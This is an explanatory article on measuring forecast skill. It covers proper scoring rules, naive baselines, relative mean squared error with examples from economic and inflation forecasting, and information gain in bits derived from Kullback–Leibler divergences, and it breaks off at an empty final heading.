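# Measuring forecast skill as information gained over a naive univariate baseline

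## What is a forecast score, and what is a naive univariate baseline?

A forecast score is a number that measures how well a forecast matched what happened. A naive univariate baseline is a simple forecast that uses only the past values of the series being forecast. For example, it might predict tomorrow's temperature from earlier temperatures. Meteorologists have long judged forecasts by comparing their scores with those of such baselines, and economists and epidemiologists do the same. One way to express the difference between the two scores is information gain, which is measured in bits, the unit information theory uses for uncertainty.

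### Point forecasts and probability forecasts

A point forecast is a single value, such as 21 degrees for tomorrow's maximum temperature. A probability forecast spreads probability over all possible outcomes. For a yes/no event, one number is enough, since a 70 per cent chance of rain implies a 30 per cent chance of none. For a quantity like temperature, the forecast is a curve called a density, and the area under the curve between two temperatures is the probability that the outcome falls between them.

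Taking the mean or median of a probability forecast gives a point forecast. Converting a point forecast into a probability forecast requires more information, because a forecast of 21 degrees does not indicate how likely 25 degrees is.

### Four scores

The two most common scores for point forecasts are the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the misses, and the mean squared error (MSE), which averages their squares. The website *Forecast verification*, a project of meteorologists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts that missed by 6, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 1 degrees. The misses add up to 28 and their squares to 100, so the MAE is 2.8 degrees and the MSE is 10 squared degrees. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the 6-degree miss accounts for about a fifth of the MAE but more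 than a third of the MSE.

The Brier score is the MSE applied to probability forecasts of yes/no events. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, each forecast scores (p − y)². A forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

The log score, which meteorologists also call ignorance, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

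log score = −log p(y)

With logarithms to base 2, the same 80 per cent forecast scores 0.32 if it rains and 2.32 if it stays dry. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite score, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

For a continuous quantity, p(y) is the probability density at the outcome. A density can exceed 1, so the log score can be negative. The score also depends on the units. Switching a series from kilowatt-hours to watt-hours adds about 10 bits to every forecast's log score.

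A fifth common score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. For a point forecast, it reduces to the absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it the most popular choice in meteorology for real-valued variables.

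These scores are all penalties, so lower is better. Most recent papers follow that convention, but some classic ones do not. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat scores as rewards that a forecaster wants to maximise, so a reader comparing results across the two conventions has to flip the signs.

### Proper scores

Brier introduced his score in 1950 because he wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The logarithmic rule goes back to Good in 1952, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy, in 1956, with the first clear statement of the general property. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of the forecast p when outcomes follow the distribution q. A score is proper if

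S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. In plain terms, forecasters who want a good score can do no better than to report what they believe. Under a strictly proper score, any other report costs them something on average.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. Under the Brier score, reporting 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 90 per cent raises the penalty to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Using the absolute difference between p and y instead of the square looks just as reasonable, but the resulting score is improper because it rewards exaggeration. The honest report then has an expected penalty of 0.42, while claiming certainty has a penalty of only 0.30.

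The zero–one loss falls between these two cases. It counts a mistake whenever the forecast is on the wrong side of one half. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives it as an example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper. The forecaster in the example gets the same score by reporting 90 per cent instead of 70.

Strictly proper scores all rank the true probability first on average, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 per cent, and one forecaster says 0 while another says 10 per cent. The Brier score favours the first, who is closer. The log score favours the second, because the event will eventually happen and the penalty for having given it a probability of 0 is infinite. Both scores are strictly proper, so choosing between them means deciding how heavily to penalise a false claim that something is impossible.

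### Calibrated forecasts

Calibration, unlike propriety, is a property of forecasts rather than scores. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. Meteorologists often call this reliability. They check it by sorting forecasts into bins and plotting how often the event occurred in each bin against the forecast probability.

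Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still differ in usefulness. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is a colleague who says "0 per cent" on half of the days and "60 per cent" on the other half, provided it rains on none of the former and on 60 per cent of the latter. The colleague's forecasts are more useful and have a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.12 against 0.21). Gneiting and Raftery use "sharpness" to mean how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and describe the goal of probability forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

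### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Even a forecaster who knows the exact distribution of the outcomes does not get a perfect log score. The expected log score in that ideal case is the entropy of the distribution:

H(q) = S(q, q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and an integral replaces it when the outcome is continuous. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) describes entropy as a measure of how well, on average, a distribution forecasts outcomes drawn from it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die 2.58 bits, and a 70 per cent chance of rain 0.88 bits.

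Entropy depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster with a radar image faces a different q, usually a narrower one, than one who knows only yesterday's weather. Entropy measures the uncertainty that no forecaster *with the same information* can remove.

Forecasting with the wrong distribution costs extra, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected size of that extra cost:

D(q‖p) = S(p, q) − H(q) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

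Suppose the true chance of rain is 70 per cent and the forecast is 90 per cent. The expected log score is 1.10 bits, of which 0.88 is entropy and the remaining 0.22 is the divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast equals the truth, which is equivalent to the log score being strictly proper. Swapping the two probabilities changes the divergence to 0.17 bits, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

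Other proper scores have their own divergences. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes that the Brier score's divergence is the squared difference between the two probabilities. In the rain example this is 0.04, which equals the rise in the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25 when the forecaster reported a probability other than the one they believed.

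The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm, which most statistical software uses, gives nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Bits are easier to read because a log score one bit lower means the forecast gave twice the probability to what happened.

### Four baselines

Suppose an office used the following amounts of electricity, in kilowatt-hours, on ten working days, Monday to Friday for two weeks:

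16, 17, 20, 21, 18, 19, 20, 24, 23, 22

The task is to forecast the eleventh day, a Monday, from these numbers and nothing else.

**Climatology** ignores the order of the values and uses their long-run distribution, which centres on the mean, 20, as the forecast. The name comes from meteorology, where the long-run distribution is usually specific to the time of year. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature on the next 4 July with a smoothed record of past 4 July maximums.

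The **random walk**, or persistence, predicts that the next value will equal the latest one, which is 22. Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* describes the mean and the random walk as the two extremes of forecasting a series from its own history, since the mean weights all past values equally and the random walk uses only the latest one.

The **seasonal naive** baseline repeats the value from one season ago. Here the season is a week of five working days, so the forecast for Monday is last Monday's value, 19. For monthly data with a yearly cycle, the forecast for next January would be last January's value.

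A first-order **autoregression**, AR(1), lies between Nau's two extremes. It starts from the latest value and moves part of the way back to the mean:

forecast = mean + φ × (latest value − mean)

With φ = 0 the forecast is the mean, and with φ = 1 it is the random walk. A simple estimate of φ multiplies each day's deviation from the mean by the next day's, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared deviations. In the office series, this gives φ = 30 / 60 = 0.5, so the forecast is 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 21.

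Each rule suits a particular kind of series. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, the historical mean is optimal when values scatter at random around a fixed level. The no-change forecast is optimal when each value is the previous one plus random noise, and the seasonal version is optimal when each value is last season's value plus random noise. AR(1) fits series that move away from their mean and gradually return to it.

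These are point forecasts, but a log score requires a probability distribution. The usual remedy is to apply each rule to the past, collect its errors, and put a normal curve around the forecast with a standard deviation equal to the root mean squared error. For the random walk, the errors are the nine day-to-day changes: 1, 3, 1, −3, 1, 1, 4, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 40, so the mean square is 4.44 and the standard deviation is 2.11. The last column of the table gives each baseline's log score if the office uses 23 kilowatt-hours on day eleven.

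| Baseline | Centre | Past errors | Standard deviation | Log score at 23 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 20 | 10 deviations from the mean | 2.45 | 3.70 |
| Random walk | 22 | 9 daily changes | 2.11 | 2.56 |
| Seasonal naive | 19 | 5 weekly changes | 3.29 | 4.11 |
| AR(1) | 21 | 9 one-day errors | 1.76 | 3.07 |

AR(1) had the smallest errors over the two weeks, but the random walk scores best on this outcome because its centre happens to be closer to 23, and a single day is very little evidence of which baseline is better. The seasonal naive baseline does badly for a more systematic reason. All five days of the second week were higher than the same days of the first, so its forecasts were too low every time, and this bias accounts for part of its wide spread.

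The spread of a random-walk forecast should also grow with the horizon. *The forecasters' toolbox*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the variance h steps ahead as h times the one-step variance. In its example of Facebook's share price in 2018, the forecast stays at 176 dollars while the variance doubles from 21 for the next trading day to 42 for the day after. The climatological variance is the same at every horizon, but the slides multiply it by 1 + 1/T, where T is the number of past values, because the mean is an estimate, so with ten past values the variance is a tenth larger.

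These formulas assume that the errors are normal and uncorrelated. Even when they are, the intervals tend to be too narrow. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explains that forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data would suggest. The AR(1) row is at risk of this because its mean, φ and errors all come from the same ten numbers.

A forecaster can also add each past error to the forecast instead of using a normal curve. For the random walk, this gives nine equally likely values for day eleven, from 19 to 26. None of them is 20, so an outcome of 20 would receive an infinite log score unless the forecaster first smooths the values into a continuous curve.

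### Accuracy and skill

Weather forecasters distinguish accuracy from skill. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to the outcomes. Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline, usually persistence or climatology. The baseline is meant to account for how easy the weather was to predict. Allan Murphy included both accuracy and skill among the nine attributes of forecast quality he set out in 1993, and the definitions on *Forecast verification* follow his.

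The ten temperature forecasts illustrate the difference between accuracy and skill. Persistence repeats the previous day's temperature, so the comparison starts on day two. From then on, the forecasts had an MAE of 2.4 degrees, which is a measure of accuracy. Persistence would have had an MAE of 4.6 degrees, and always forecasting 14 degrees, the website's assumed climatological value for the site, would have had an MAE of 4.8. The forecasts showed skill because their error was about half that of either baseline.

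## Why report improvement over a baseline instead of the raw score?

Economists have compared forecasts with simple rules since at least 1942, when W. Braddock Hickman did so in a study of interest rates. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) explained why. They distinguished absolute accuracy from relative accuracy, which is how much a forecast adds to what a quick and cheap method would have provided. Meteorologists make a similar distinction between accuracy and skill.

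Mincer and Zarnowitz started from the econometrician Henri Theil's remark that the quality of a forecast depends on the quality of the decision it leads to. Taken literally, this means dividing the money a forecast saves by the money it costs. They had figures for neither, so they measured the benefit as the reduction in error compared with a cheaper method, extrapolation of the series' own past. They chose extrapolation mostly because it is simple and quick, and because the forecaster nearly always has at least the recent history of the series. They also assumed that most forecasters extrapolate to some degree, so a forecast that beats pure extrapolation must contain some other useful information.

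### The ratio of mean squared errors

Their index is the relative mean squared error:

RM = MSE of the forecast / MSE of the baseline

A perfect forecast has an RM of 0, a forecast that matches the baseline has an RM of 1, and anything above 1 is worse than the baseline.

Their baselines were autoregressions on the last two or five quarters. They refitted the equations for each year's forecast, using data from 1947 up to the year before, so that the baseline had roughly the information the forecaster had. The exception was the number of past quarters, which they chose afterwards to minimize the errors.

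An AR(1) baseline shows what the bottom of the ratio measures. If a series has variance σ² and each value has a correlation of ρ with the one before, the MSE of the AR(1) forecast is

(1 − ρ²) σ²

A series is hard to extrapolate if it varies a lot, or if its latest value is a poor guide to the next one. The formula multiplies these two sources of difficulty.

Theil had already proposed a similar index, now known as Theil's U, with the random walk as the baseline. If F is the forecast and Y the outcome,

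U = √[ Σ (Fₜ − Yₜ)² / Σ (Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁)² ]

The bottom of the fraction is the sum of the random walk's squared errors, so U is the square root of RM for that baseline. In the office electricity example, the squared errors of the AR(1) rule add up to 28 and the squared daily changes to 40, so U is 0.84. This is somewhat too favorable, because the rule was fitted to the same days. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, calculated ratios of this kind for eight sets of American business forecasts. For gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents produce, the ratios ranged from 0.32 to 0.68.

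### Some series are harder to forecast than others

Mincer and Zarnowitz argued that raw errors are not comparable when forecasts cover different dates or different variables. The table illustrates this with their results on annual forecasts for 1953–63 from three sources, labelled E, F and G, which included a large opinion poll and small teams of business analysts. It gives the root mean squared errors as percentages of each series' average level.

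| Series | Source | Forecast error (%) | Autoregression's error (%) | RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | E | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.18 |
| GNP | F | 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.33 |
| GNP | G | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.27 |
| Consumption | E | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.85 |
| Consumption | F | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| Plant and equipment spending | E | 9.0 | 5.7 | 2.48 |
| Industrial production | E | 4.0 | 6.4 | 0.40 |
| Industrial production | F | 3.1 | 6.4 | 0.23 |
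| Industrial production | G | 3.2 | 6.4 | 0.25 |

Source F's forecasts of GNP and consumption had the same raw error, 1.9 per cent, but consumption was much easier to extrapolate. F's MSE was two thirds lower than the autoregression's for GNP and only a seventh lower for consumption. Its industrial production forecasts had a larger percentage error than either, yet they had the best RM of all nine sets of forecasts. Six of the nine sets beat the baseline.

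Difficulty also changes with the horizon. Source G forecast the change in GNP from one to four quarters ahead, and its MSE rose almost sixfold, from 37 to 211 (in squared billions of dollars). The autoregression's MSE rose from 53 to 221. Much of the deterioration therefore came from the longer horizon, which made both methods less accurate. But G's advantage also nearly vanished, as RM rose from 0.70 to 0.96.

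The choice of score can affect where forecasters look for improvements. Zarnowitz found that consumption forecasts had smaller relative errors than forecasts of government spending, and much smaller ones than forecasts of investment. Someone looking only at those errors would try to improve the investment forecasts. But the consumption forecasts often did worse than the other two when each was compared with a rule that added the average past change to the latest value. Consumption had been rising so steadily that the rule was hard to beat. Zarnowitz concluded that the forecasters were neglecting information in the series' own past, and that consumption might offer the most room for improvement.

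Dividing by a baseline's error only partly removes differences in difficulty. Mincer and Zarnowitz found that forecasters did relatively poorly both on very volatile series, such as plant and equipment spending, and on very smooth ones, such as consumption. The result also depends on the baseline. Zarnowitz's forecasters seemed to predict industrial production better than GNP relative to extrapolation. But industrial production figures come out monthly, and the order reversed when he started the random walk from November's figure instead of the third quarter's.

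### High correlations without skill

Correlation is a poor way to compare forecasts of different series when the series have trends, even though it has no units. Source E's consumption forecasts had a squared correlation of 0.995 with the outcomes, but their MSE was nearly three times that of the autoregression. The random walk, which always predicted no change, had a squared correlation of 0.99 with consumption. When Mincer and Zarnowitz correlated predicted *changes* in consumption with actual changes, the figure for source E fell to 0.44.

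Part of the problem is that correlation ignores bias. Source E's forecasts averaged $288 billion while the outcomes averaged $296 billion, and this consistent underestimate accounted for about three quarters of the MSE. Correcting both the forecasts and the autoregression for such errors in hindsight lowers E's RM from 2.85 to 0.38. So E's forecasts contained useful information, but anyone who took them at face value would have done better with the autoregression.

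A squared correlation, r², is already a relative score, but its baseline is very easy to beat. For a forecast with no bias or scaling errors, 1 − r² is the MSE divided by the variance of the series. That variance is the MSE of always forecasting the mean, which works very badly for a series that keeps growing. An AR(1) has an MSE of (1 − ρ²) times the variance, so a forecast beats it only if r² is larger than ρ². If ρ is 0.99, even a forecast with an r² of 0.97 does worse than the AR(1), because its MSE is 3 per cent of the variance, against about 2 per cent for the AR(1).

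### A costly method should beat a cheap one

A forecast may be accurate enough for its users and still waste money if a cheaper extrapolation is about as accurate. Mincer and Zarnowitz argued that the extrapolation then has the comparative advantage. They described RM as an index of the marginal productivity of forecasting, meaning what the forecaster's work adds, rather than of the forecast's total accuracy.

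Comparing forecasts with a baseline was important in the 1960s and 1970s, when economists were building large econometric models, systems of equations that link variables such as investment, wages and interest rates. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, compared seven of them. His "minimal standard" was that a model should forecast more accurately than a mechanical scheme containing no economic information. He also saw the comparison as a check on whether the economic information in the model was valid.

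Earlier tests had given mixed results. Cooper recounts that Carl Christ tested two versions of the Klein–Goldberger model, an annual model of the American economy, and found that naive rules did better. Daniel Suits then showed that a later version did better than the rules Christ had used. Jon Cunnyngham compared the model with autoregressions and found that the autoregressions did better.

Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, similarly compared univariate models with a large model built by the Federal Reserve Board and two universities. Studies like Nelson's and Cooper's helped make univariate models popular in the 1970s because they suggested that a few coefficients fitted to one series could compete with a model of the whole economy. An econometric model that loses such a comparison can still be useful for estimating what a tax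 cut would do, which an autoregression cannot do, but the loss is a good reason not to pay for its forecasts.

### American inflation after 1984

A forecast's raw score and its improvement over a baseline can move in opposite directions. The best-known example concerns the Phillips curve. In its modern form, inflation stays steady at a certain rate of unemployment and rises when unemployment falls below that rate. The estimate of that rate from American data for 1960–83 is about 6 per cent. At 5 per cent unemployment, the curve predicted that inflation would rise by 0.6 percentage points over the following year.

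Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared Phillips curve forecasts with the naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. None of the Phillips curve forecasts was more accurate than the naive one over the previous 15 years. They were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would go up or down.

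*The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the naive rule was 88 per cent more accurate than a textbook Phillips curve and at least 4 per cent more accurate than a version that used an index of 85 economic indicators. A version that used past values of unemployment and inflation was about as accurate as the rule. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts were too, with errors from 1984 to 1996 that were 1.01 times those of the rule. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should abandon the search for better forecasting models based on the Phillips curve.

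The inflation forecasts behind this result had unusually small errors, even though the result makes them sound bad. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, showed both facts by including the earlier period. For each quarter from 1970 to 2004, they fitted their models using only observations up to that date and forecast inflation in the GDP price index. Their baseline was an autoregression. The table gives some of their results for forecasts four quarters ahead. They published the baseline's error and the RMs, and the other errors are the baseline's error multiplied by the square root of RM.

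| Forecast | Error 1970–83 (points) | RM 1970–83 | Error 1984–2004 (points) | RM 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.89 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Atkeson and Ohanian's naive rule | 1.95 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Phillips curve with capacity utilisation | 1.68 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| Phillips curve with GDP growth | 1.82 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |

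All the forecast errors fell by more than half, but over the same period the Phillips curves went from being more accurate than the autoregression to being less accurate. Stock and Watson say that inflation became both easier and harder to forecast, "depending on one's point of view". Forecasts could more easily come close to actual inflation, but it was harder to improve on a univariate rule.

They attribute the smaller errors to inflation itself becoming less volatile. They split inflation into a slowly moving trend and temporary disturbances that vanish by the next quarter. The temporary disturbances were about as large after 1984 as before, but the standard deviation of shocks to the trend fell from nearly 1.5 points in the 1970s and early 1980s to less than 0.2 after 1990. In their model, the expected squared error of a four-quarter forecast fell from 1.99 to 0.35, mostly because future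 trend shocks were smaller. The improvement doesn't show that forecasters became more skilled, because a mechanical rule improved just as much.

The calmer trend also explains why the naive rule started to do well. Averaging several quarters works better when the trend hardly moves, because the temporary disturbances partly cancel out. The latest quarter is the best guide to the trend's current level when the trend moves a lot. Atkeson and Ohanian's rule averages four quarters, which happened to be close to the best weighting for the period after 1984 but was a poor one for the 1970s.

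Stock and Watson are less certain why the Phillips curves did worse relative to the baseline. Unemployment and output became less volatile in the mid-1980s, so they helped less in forecasting. The Phillips curve models also contained an autoregression, so they shared its problems when the behaviour of inflation changed. These comparisons have a lot of sampling error. The naive rule's RM of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.18, so its lead over the autoregression could easily be luck, and Stock and Watson cite work by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken that found the statistical evidence against the Phillips curve inconclusive. A later reply, *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?*, reports little change in forecast accuracy when the baseline is a noncausal autoregression, a model that relates inflation to both its past and future values.

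### When the raw score is enough

A baseline is unnecessary for ranking forecasters who predicted exactly the same things. Suppose two forecasters have average scores of A and B, where lower is better, and the baseline scores C. Their improvements over the baseline are C − A and C − B, and the difference between them is

(C − A) − (C − B) = B − A

When two forecasters are compared against the same baseline, the baseline cancels out, so the one with the better raw score also has the larger improvement, by the same margin. Dividing both MSEs by the baseline MSE doesn't change the order either. In Mincer and Zarnowitz's results for GNP, G comes first, F second and E last on both measures. Only the comparison with the baseline shows that E was also worse than an autoregression.

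Measuring error relative to a baseline can change the ranking of forecasters whose targets differ, even slightly. Zarnowitz's source B forecast GNP from 1953 to 1963 with a root mean squared error of 10.7 billion dollars, while source C covered only 1958 to 1963 and had an error of 11.0 billion. But the random walk also did worse in C's years, and relative to it C did slightly better than B, with a ratio of 0.42 against 0.44. I would not make much of so small a gap, and the ranking reverses again if the baseline is the average past change.

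People who act on forecasts are affected by the raw errors, whatever the baseline would have done. A firm that fixes its prices for a year, for example, might tolerate a typical error of up to one percentage point in its inflation forecasts. In 1970–83, the Phillips curve with unemployment had skill because it beat the autoregression, but its typical error of 1.77 points was too large for this firm. After 1984, its typical error of 0.75 points was small enough, even though it no longer beat the autoregression and so had no skill. The firm would still have done better with the autoregression, which was simpler and more accurate.

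Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. In the comparisons Zarnowitz lists in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?*, professional forecasts always had smaller errors than naive rules. He still asks whether even the best forecasts are good enough to base economic policy on, and thinks the question probably has no single clear answer. One reason for doubt is that the largest errors came around recessions, so forecasts can beat a baseline on average and still fail policymakers when they most need a warning. Real GNP fell in 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, but eight of the ten forecasts Zarnowitz could study for those years had predicted continued growth.

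Relative scores also don't measure how much an improvement is worth. An RM of 0.5 would mean cutting the typical error from $15.4 billion to $10.9 billion for GNP, but from $1.9 billion to $1.3 billion for plant and equipment spending. Mincer and Zarnowitz acknowledged that their index ranks forecasts by economic return only under special assumptions, including that the same constants link errors to benefits and costs for every forecast. That assumption is hard to believe when the forecasts are used for different decisions.

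The raw score measures how wrong a forecast is likely to be, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on it. Anyone deciding whether to pay for the forecast, or whether the theory behind it helps, needs the relative score, which measures how much the forecaster added to what could be predicted from the series' own past. Judging whether forecasters have improved over several decades takes both. Stock and Watson make this easy by reporting the baseline's error in percentage points and every other forecast's error relative to it. For example, at eight quarters ahead after 1984, their autoregression had an error of 0.73 points and the Phillips curve with unemployment had an RM of 1.78, which means the Phillips curve was typically wrong by 0.97 points.

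## How is an information gain built from two divergences?

The relative mean squared error compares two point forecasts by the size of their errors, while the information gain compares two probability forecasts by how far each is from the true distribution of the outcome. It is the baseline's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth minus the forecast's, so it is positive when the forecast is closer to the truth than the baseline is. This definition is usable even though the true distribution is unknown, because the unknown part is the same in both divergences and cancels, leaving a difference between two log scores.

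### The derivation

Let p be the true distribution of the outcome y, f the forecast and b the baseline. Then

gain = D(p‖b) − D(p‖f)

Each divergence is an expected log ratio, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

D(p‖b) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log b(y)

D(p‖f) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log f(y)

The first sum on the right is the same in both lines. It is minus the entropy of p, and neither the forecast nor the baseline appears in it. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

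gain = Σ p(y) log f(y) − Σ p(y) log b(y) = E[log f(y) − log b(y)]

The truth p is still there, but only as the distribution over which the expectation runs. Since the outcomes come from that distribution, averaging over them gives an estimate. After T forecasts,

estimated gain = (1/T) Σ [log f(yₜ) − log b(yₜ)]

where each forecast and each baseline is the one for that occasion. This is the baseline's mean log score minus the forecast's. For a continuous quantity, f and b are densities and the sums become integrals. A change of units then shifts both scores by the same amount, so the gain doesn't depend on the units.

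Neither divergence can be calculated on its own. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, point out that the entropy of the truth is unknown, so a forecaster cannot tell when a forecast has become perfect. Betancourt (2015), in *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison*, adds that even a known divergence would be hard to interpret, because there is no natural threshold below which a model is good enough. But the difference between two divergences is meaningful, and outcomes are enough to estimate it. It doesn't show how far a forecast is from perfect, so a gain of 0.2 bits could be nearly all that anyone could achieve or a small part of it.

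The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the true distribution p gives rain a 70 per cent chance and the forecast f gives it 100 per cent. D(p‖f) is infinite, because the forecast rules out a dry day, which has a 30 per cent chance. Swapping the two gives D(f‖p) = 0.51 bits, a mild penalty for a serious mistake. Betancourt uses D(p‖f) because D(f‖p) compares the two distributions only where the forecast puts probability.

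The same cancellation works for other proper scores. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) splits any expected score into an entropy and a divergence, so a difference between two Brier scores is also a difference between two divergences.

### A rain forecast worked through

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70 per cent, the forecast is 60 per cent and the baseline is 50 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, the divergences are

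D(p‖b) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.119 bits

D(p‖f) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) = 0.031 bits

and the gain is 0.119 − 0.031 = 0.088 bits. The forecast is too cautious, but it has covered about three quarters of the distance from the baseline to the truth.

Someone who doesn't know the 70 per cent can get the same answer from a record of the weather. On a rainy day the forecast gave the outcome 0.6 and the baseline gave it 0.5, so the forecast gains log(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 bits. On a dry day it loses 0.322 bits, because it gave the outcome 0.4 instead of 0.5. If it rains on 70 days out of 100, the average is

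0.7 × 0.263 − 0.3 × 0.322 = 0.088 bits

A real record of 100 days would rarely contain exactly 70 rainy ones, so the estimate would also have a sampling error.

### What counts as the truth?

The derivation needs a true distribution, and people disagree about what that means. Roulston and Smith define it for the weather by taking every state of the atmosphere consistent with the observations and evolving each one forward under the real atmosphere's dynamics. Lad and Sanfilippo (2018), in *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions*, follow the statistician Bruno de Finetti in holding that a probability is always someone's opinion and that no hidden distribution generates the data.

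Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological forecasts should be evaluated using information theory*, avoid the problem by using the observation as the truth. If it rained, they give rain a probability of 1. That distribution has zero entropy, so its divergence from the forecast is the forecast's log score.

The gain is the same on all these views. Suppose that the 70 per cent chance of rain is an average over two equally common kinds of day, one on which rain is certain and one on which it has a 40 per cent chance. A meteorologist who could tell them apart would put the true probability at 100 or 40 per cent, never 70. The forecast is still 60 per cent every day, and the baseline is still 50 per cent. The table shows the results, in bits, when the truth is taken to be the original 70 per cent, these finer probabilities or the observations themselves.

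| What counts as the truth | Entropy | Baseline's divergence | Forecast's divergence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every day | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 100% or 40%, by kind of day | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.427 | 0.088 |
| The observed outcome | 0 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.088 |

Defining the true probability p more finely increases the forecast's and the baseline's divergences from it by the same amount. The forecast therefore looks nearly perfect under the first definition and poor under the second, but its information gain over the baseline is 0.088 bits under both. Someone who, like de Finetti, doesn't believe a true probability exists can still calculate this gain from the two log scores.

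### What a bit means

Raising 2 to the power of the gain gives the factor by which the forecast typically raised the probability of what happened. In the rain example this is 2^0.088 = 1.06, or 6 per cent. The factor is a geometric mean, meaning that the individual factors are multiplied together and not added. It was 1.2 on rainy days and 0.8 on dry ones, and ten days with seven rainy ones give

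1.2⁷ × 0.8³ = 1.83

which is 1.06 multiplied by itself ten times, apart from rounding.

An ordinary average of the factors would reward exaggeration. The 60 per cent forecast has an average of 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.08, while a 95 per cent forecast, with factors of 1.9 and 0.1, would have an average of 1.36. Averaging the logarithms of the factors instead ranks the 60 per cent forecast higher, because the occasional factor of 0.1 then counts for much more.

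Suppose a bookmaker believes the baseline of 50 per cent and returns twice the stake on a winning bet. Each day, a gambler who believes the 60 per cent forecast puts 60 per cent of their money on rain and 40 per cent on no rain. Their money is multiplied by 1.2 when it rains and by 0.8 when it doesn't. These are the same factors as before, so after ten days, seven of them rainy, they have 83 per cent more than they started with. A gambler who believes a 95 per cent forecast, and so puts 95 per cent on rain and 5 per cent on no rain, loses 91 per cent of their money over the same ten days.

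In 1956, John Kelly worked out that gamblers make their money grow fastest over many bets by splitting their stakes in proportion to their probabilities. Roulston and Smith use this strategy to show that the gambler's long-run growth rate, in bits per bet, is the bookmaker's expected log score minus the gambler's. The information gain is this growth rate when the bookmaker sets fair odds from the baseline. Real bookmakers keep a margin, and many decisions don't allow stakes to be split freely, so the information gain seldom equals an actual return.

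Roulston and Smith's example uses temperatures at London's Heathrow airport over almost two years from February 1999. The forecasts of whether each day would be warmer or colder than average for the time of year came from an ensemble, a set of 51 runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Without a forecast, the two outcomes are equally likely and the log score is 1 bit. For forecasts up to three days ahead, the average score was about 0.63 bits, a gain of 0.37 bits. With that gain, a gambler offered even odds could have expected their money to grow by 29 per cent per bet. By nine days ahead, the gain had vanished.

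To turn the ensemble into probabilities, Roulston and Smith counted the runs on each side of the average and added one imaginary run, split equally between the two. If all 51 real runs were warm, the forecast probability of warmth was 99 per cent, not 100. Such a forecast gains 0.99 bits when right and loses 5.7 bits when wrong, so a few confident mistakes can cancel the gains from many correct forecasts.

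### Claimed and delivered information

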